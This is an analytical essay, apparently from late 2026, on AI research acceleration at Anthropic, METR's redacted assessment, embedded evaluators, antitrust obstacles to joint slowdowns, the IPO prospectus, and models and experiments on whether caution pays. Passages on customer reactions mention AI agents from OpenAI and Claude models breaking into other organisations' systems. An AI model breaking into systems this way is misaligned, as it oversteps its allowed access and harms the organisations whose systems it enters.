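In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, but their estimate and METR's could also both be roughly right, because faster staff don't speed up every part of the work. If half the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster.

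Most of the acceleration is hard to see from outside because it involves models Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training one such model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of this sequence. By this timeline, Anthropic did not immediately stop its own training after the call, though he had asked for coordinated pacing rather than a halt, and stopping a training run immediately might have wasted a lot of money.

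METR's finding supports Amodei's stated reason for wanting to slow down, which was that AI was accelerating its own development. It also makes Anthropic's six-week delay look small. Even if the delay stopped all progress at the company, which it doesn't, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at twice the old pace would still bring about 21 months' worth of progress at the old rate.

METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy, though this was her own reading and not a formal ruling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the policy. That analysis would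 matter more for Anthropic's promises than any essay, because a threshold has little value if the company can cross it without changing what it does.

### What outsiders can check

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

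McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, and they justify removing much the same information, so readers can't tell which mattered more. A government body, or a second group of evaluators, could read the full evidence without making it public.

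METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and wrote that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. Six months later, METR estimated that such acceleration was under way.

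In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The evaluators could enter the offices, read internal risk assessments and publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors have the legal authority to order a bank to change its behaviour, while embedded evaluators can only report what they find, and the company decides how much they see.

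By 30 November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's study was separate and had started earlier. Zvi welcomed the commitments but wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. An evaluator could verify the delays fairly easily, since a large training run uses a lot of computing power. It would be harder to check that nobody had used a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days, because the same coding session can serve both safety and capability work.

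This commitment is also an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a company's good practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The effect works best if Anthropic leads the industry, and he admits that leading also accelerates AI. Zvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. OpenAI made its promise on evaluators within days, which shows how quickly an easy commitment can spread. Going six weeks without pretraining is harder, so competitors may be less keen to copy it.

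### Why competitors need legal cover

Amodei's September plan depends on developers slowing down together, and American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Executives who break it can go to prison, and victims can recover triple damages. If Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models until March, their customers would lose a choice, and courts may see that as an agreement to limit supply. Safety would be a weak defence after the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling on engineers.

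This suspicion has a sound basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. A private agreement among AI developers could likewise slow down safeguards or keep prices high while the developers described it as caution.

The law also makes it harder for companies to make useful conditional promises. Some safety policies let a company relax its precautions if its competitors relax theirs, and the best answer to these clauses would be a promise to slow down if competitors do too. But a company that makes this promise to competitors could appear to be inviting them into an illegal agreement, especially if the promise includes dates. Companies can more safely copy one another's announcements, as OpenAI did with evaluators, provided each decides independently.

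Amodei asked the government to mediate, or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bipartisan bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced in July would create an antitrust exemption for AI laboratories. As Mills describes it, the bill covers sharing information about distillation and other national security threats, and leaves the ban on price-fixing in place. It might help OpenAI and Anthropic share what they know about Moonshot's accounts, but it's much less clear that it would let them agree on when to train a model.

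Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought the safety campaign looked like an anti-competitive scheme in disguise. He objected that "market-dominant" laboratories would set the rules and safety standards for everyone else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body, which critics feared would exclude smaller companies and developers of open models. Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel.

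An exemption could answer some of these objections if it covered only tests, incidents and the timing of dangerous training runs. Officials could attend the meetings and publish a record, smaller developers could take part, and the exemption could expire unless Congress renewed it. None of this would remove the advantage a joint slowdown gives to the developer in the lead when it begins. The checkpoints Amodei proposed would reduce that advantage, since a developer behind the leader could continue development until it reached the same level of capability.

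The government may not need a new law, because the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets companies make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The act gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials would have to decide that slowing AI served national defence, and Trump had said "whoever wins AI, wins" when he dismissed Amodei's September proposal.

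## What markets, models and experiments show about whether caution pays

Developers that can't safely agree to slow down together must each decide how much caution they can sustain alone. The decision is easier if customers and investors reward caution. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives some evidence about whether they do, because the company first had to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks for potential investors.

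### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's reputation for caution has evidently not kept businesses away. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900.

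Whether it attracted them is harder to tell. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, since no customer asks for a less safe product. But Anthropic gave investors little evidence of this. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes a draft that Reuters reviewed. In it, the company did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, and said that the returns were unclear and that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. In a separate post, Anthropic said safety work used 6 per cent of its research computing, but that figure covers only one sample week in July.

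Anthropic was more specific about the possible drawbacks of caution. It warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less restricted competitors, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. Some safeguards, such as keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, may also put customers off directly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic discusses this data retention in the prospectus.

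Falling behind competitors matters a lot to a company that depends on new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A delay would cost less than that share suggests, because many customers would have kept using the previous model. But Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it has to pay however well its models sell. Nearly all its revenue comes from AI, so it could not cover a bad year with income from another business, such as advertising.

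Anthropic also warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Open models are part of that threat, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Political conflict is another risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection.

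Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also found that its main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to competitors if the plan failed. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's argument that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, which gives the company a way to reconcile this plan with its public warnings. The argument may be partly true, but it would let a company describe almost any spending on capability as spending on safety.

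Dario Amodei was making a different case to critics in October. When Nathan Calvin of Encode asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, Amodei listed decisions that had cost it something. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included the Pentagon dispute, the ban on Chinese-owned customers, the delayed release of Mythos and a recent contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic emphasised the cost of its caution to people who care about safety and played it down to people buying shares. It would have little reason to do that if it expected investors to pay extra for caution.

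### How much weight a prospectus deserves

A company writes a prospectus partly to sell shares and partly to avoid lawsuits. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over important omissions as well as false statements, and the company is generally liable even for honest mistakes. An investor has a much weaker case if the company warned about what went wrong. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that approved disclosures would limit Anthropic's liability for fraud if disaster struck.

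Anthropic therefore had good reason to list every risk its lawyers could identify. Its IPO filing has 93 pages of them, and Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning that safeguards "could" slow Anthropic down is weak evidence that they have, because the company would have included it even if the chance were small.

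Vague promises are weak evidence too. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 42 references by Anthropic to its "Company Purpose", which is to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic also says it cannot assure anyone that it will achieve this purpose, so an investor could hardly sue if it didn't.

Statements about the past deserve the most weight because they are specific and courts can check them. They include the disclosure of the training delay and the figures for revenue, large customers and the share of sales from recent models, although the third-quarter figures are unaudited.

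### What customers pay for

Vercel runs a platform that sends software developers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026 open models processed more than half of the text on the platform, up from 13 per cent in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic, whose models are closed, still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending. It must have processed less than half of the text, so its customers paid on average at least about twice as much per unit of text as customers using other companies' models.

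Customers seem to send routine work to cheap models and keep paying more for Claude when quality matters. The pattern is similar on OpenRouter, where open models get a large share of use and closed models get most of the spending. Both marketplaces serve developers who can switch models easily, so ordinary companies may switch more slowly than these developers do.

Customers may pay a premium for Claude because it is good at coding, which is a simpler explanation than Anthropic's reputation for caution. That reputation has not protected Anthropic from falling prices. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September.

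Third-quarter sales are a rough test of whether customers punish developers for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave customers worried about safety a reason to move to Anthropic. But Anthropic's growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 45 per cent in the third, and Mowshowitz judged that it had struggled compared with OpenAI. He blamed unpopular Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and Fable's data retention. If he is right about data retention, a precaution lost Anthropic some business. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and large companies can't change suppliers in a few weeks.

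Surveys suggest that buyers consider safety, at least in some sense. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. Among companies that had changed models, 46 per cent gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than gave price (44 per cent) or performance (42 per cent). But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the question combined safety with security. Companies worried about leaking customer records would have chosen the same answer as those worried about biological weapons, and the first group is probably much larger.

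### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced its training delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion. Investors weren't alarmed by the delay, and some commentators thought they approved of it. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports the view that stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company.

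However, the shares had several other reasons to rise that day:

- The index company MSCI added them to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy, as *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) points out.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
- Traders were speculating that November's revenue had exceeded expectations, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).
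- The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters.
- Technology shares rose generally, with the Nasdaq index up 1.45 per cent.

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved given the rest of the market, subtract that from its actual movement, and check whether the difference is unusually large for that company. Subtracting the Nasdaq's rise still leaves more than 14 percentage points. But Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to establish how much its shares normally move in a day. The shares had also just climbed 24 per cent, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to $91.88 at the close on the 27th, without any announcement of a delay.

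The timing is also a problem. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had delayed training a model, so the price should have reflected at least part of this news before 30 November. Amodei's proposals for regulation came out the same day, and investors may have been reacting to those.

Even a longer record might not show that investors value safety for its own sake. They might expect a careful company to get along better with regulators, or think six weeks is too short to matter. The rise also didn't reflect universal praise from people who work on AI safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from them, though Anthropic once counted them as its closest ally.

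Shareholders would find it hard to stop Anthropic from being careful. Its seven founders hold special shares, and the Los Angeles Times reports that public shareholders have no say in how the company is run. A falling share price could still put pressure on Anthropic, because it pays staff partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to buy computing power.

### Do independent ratings match the claims?

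Customers and investors can reward caution only if they can recognise it. Two groups publish ratings that don't depend on how developers describe themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company out of 100, with one point for each listed item it discloses about its data, computing power, risks and customers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The table shows results from the December 2025 editions.

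| Developer | Transparency score out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |

Anthropic is more careful than its largest competitors, as it claims, but it still withheld more than half of the information the Stanford group looked for, and OpenAI received the same letter grade for safety. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

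The evidence is weaker for the claim that open-weight developers are more open. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of their best models, yet they disclosed less than Anthropic, which had published none. Someone with a model's weights can study how it behaves without learning which books it was trained on or what dangers its developer found. IBM also publishes weights and discloses nearly everything, though it has less to lose because it doesn't sell one of the leading models.

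These editions appeared before Mythos, the break-ins and the delays of 2026, so they can't show how careful each company was that year. The safety grades also depend partly on what developers choose to publish, so a careful company that publishes little may get a worse grade than it deserves.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Many people at AI companies think a developer has to lead the industry to make it safer. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic includes a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already published a simple model of the relationship between leadership and safety in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Four quantities matter:

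- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety is a number from 0 to 1. It is the probability that a team's AI turns out safe if the team wins.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- Enmity, also from 0 to 1, is how much each team dislikes losing to another. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

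A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 minus the enmity if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities. The leader has a capability of 0.5, the rival has 0.3, and the enmity between them is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, its score is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. To beat that, the rival has to reduce its own safety to just under 0.05. It would then have less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so winning is worth slightly less than 0.05 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05. The rival therefore has no reason to cut its precautions to win.

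If the leader is more careful and chooses 0.30, the rival can win with a safety level of just under 0.10, which is worth almost 0.10 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the rival overtakes the leader and the AI that gets built is much less safe. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which still leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

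The table applies the same formula to other leads. The numbers illustrate how the model works and don't predict anything about real developers.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster when enmity is 0.8 | Chance of disaster when enmity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |

Doubling the leading team's lead increases caution as much as halving the enmity between teams. This supports Amodei's argument that a larger American lead over China would give American developers more time for safety work. It also suggests that hostile talk about defeating China can be dangerous, since teams that hate losing will take bigger risks to win.

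The argument about second place looks weaker in this model. When a careful company starts to catch up, it reduces the leader's advantage, so the leader can't be as cautious without losing its lead. If the rival in the example raised its capability from 0.3 to 0.45, the leader could maintain a safety level of only about 0.06. The careful company would improve safety only if it overtook the leader and built a larger advantage than the old leader had, or if it were much less averse to losing. Anthropic may have done the first, but the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart.

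Armstrong and his co-authors also found that having more teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions it might otherwise keep. Public capability tests could therefore make a race more dangerous, while evidence that a rival is taking precautions might make it safer. Ideally, an evaluator inside a company would publish the company's safeguards and keep its fastest methods secret, which is roughly what Anthropic's redactions from METR's study were meant to do.

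The teams in the model run a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and can recover from a lost month. Real developers also answer to customers and governments. Precautions don't always slow them down, since a system that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. Many developers also doubt that a disaster is likely, so the fear of one restrains them less than it restrains the teams in the model.

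### An experiment with two competing players

People don't necessarily behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race online in pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. They could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk.

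Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development moved them one and a half. The table shows how many points a player earned in each round.

| Player's choice | Other player chose Safe | Other player chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

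These rules give players an incentive to take just a little risk. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points, while the other gets 8.6. Even where the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a single Unsafe choice in nine carries a risk of only 6.7 per cent, so the player who makes it can expect about 103 points.

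The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. Players were no less likely to choose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. People who had avoided risk in an earlier test were no more likely than other players to choose Safe. The small risk from each Unsafe choice may partly explain these results, because half a step is enough to win at either maximum.

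When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied each other. When the two players were level and one had last chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. If developers behave like this, one company's carelessness could spread to the others, and the conditional clauses in their safety frameworks would allow it.

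The effect in the title, falling behind, is less certain. When both players had last chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player had fallen behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and barely so (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other). For a player who had last chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Both researchers acknowledge this, and also that their method can't show that one choice caused the next.

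In a simulated population of players who switch to whichever strategy earns more, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. Starting with Safe and then copying did best only at 90 per cent. A developer that expects to pay for its own accidents might therefore begin carefully, but it would stop being careful if its competitors didn't follow.

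Players in the experiment risked only their own winnings. A real accident can also hurt people outside the company, which gives a developer less reason to avoid it than the players had. Real executives can talk to each other, make public promises and lose customers over a scandal, which might make them more careful. They also have far more at stake than online volunteers. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, helped fund the research.

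### When customers' losses make a provider careful

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds its model around customers, which neither the race model nor the experiment includes. One AI provider sells access to several companies that compete with each other. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's.

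The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can add training of its own before competing for customers. Tsoy writes an agency's cost of serving a customer as:

cost = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *N* is the total amount of useful safety training. The exponent β describes how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. The provider's training counts for less than the agency's own, because it fits the agency's work less closely, but every agency benefits from it.

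The provider never pays for an accident, but it still gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. However, it can't collect the whole benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agencies each lose $100,000 a year to the chatbot's mistakes, and that $300,000 of extra training would halve those losses. The training is worth doing because it would save the agencies $500,000 in total. But if the provider can recover only 40 per cent of the savings through higher prices, it gets $200,000 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying the remaining $100,000 together, but each negotiates separately. With 20 agencies, the provider would get $400,000, which is more than the training costs.

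The agencies compete to be safer than each other, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But strong competition also reduces their profits, which can leave them less to gain from any improvement. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum never reduces safety in his model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. He also finds that a provider invests more if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges by the token, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for many of their business customers.

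This is the best theoretical case that caution pays, at least for faults that cost customers money. But Tsoy assumes a single main provider, while real customers can choose among several closed models and many open ones. In his equations, a provider with less bargaining power invests less in safety, so cheap open models could weaken the incentive. They could also strengthen it if closed companies tried to justify their higher prices by being more reliable. We can't tell from the Vercel evidence which effect is larger.

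Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers have the least reason to pay for safety. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice. But if someone used the same model to start a pandemic, the harm would fall on everybody, and the agency would have gained almost nothing by paying more for a model that prevented it.

Lawsuits can only partly correct this, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion on 30 November, so a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost its shareholders no more than one that did $1.42 trillion. Insurers sometimes compensate for this limit by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News.
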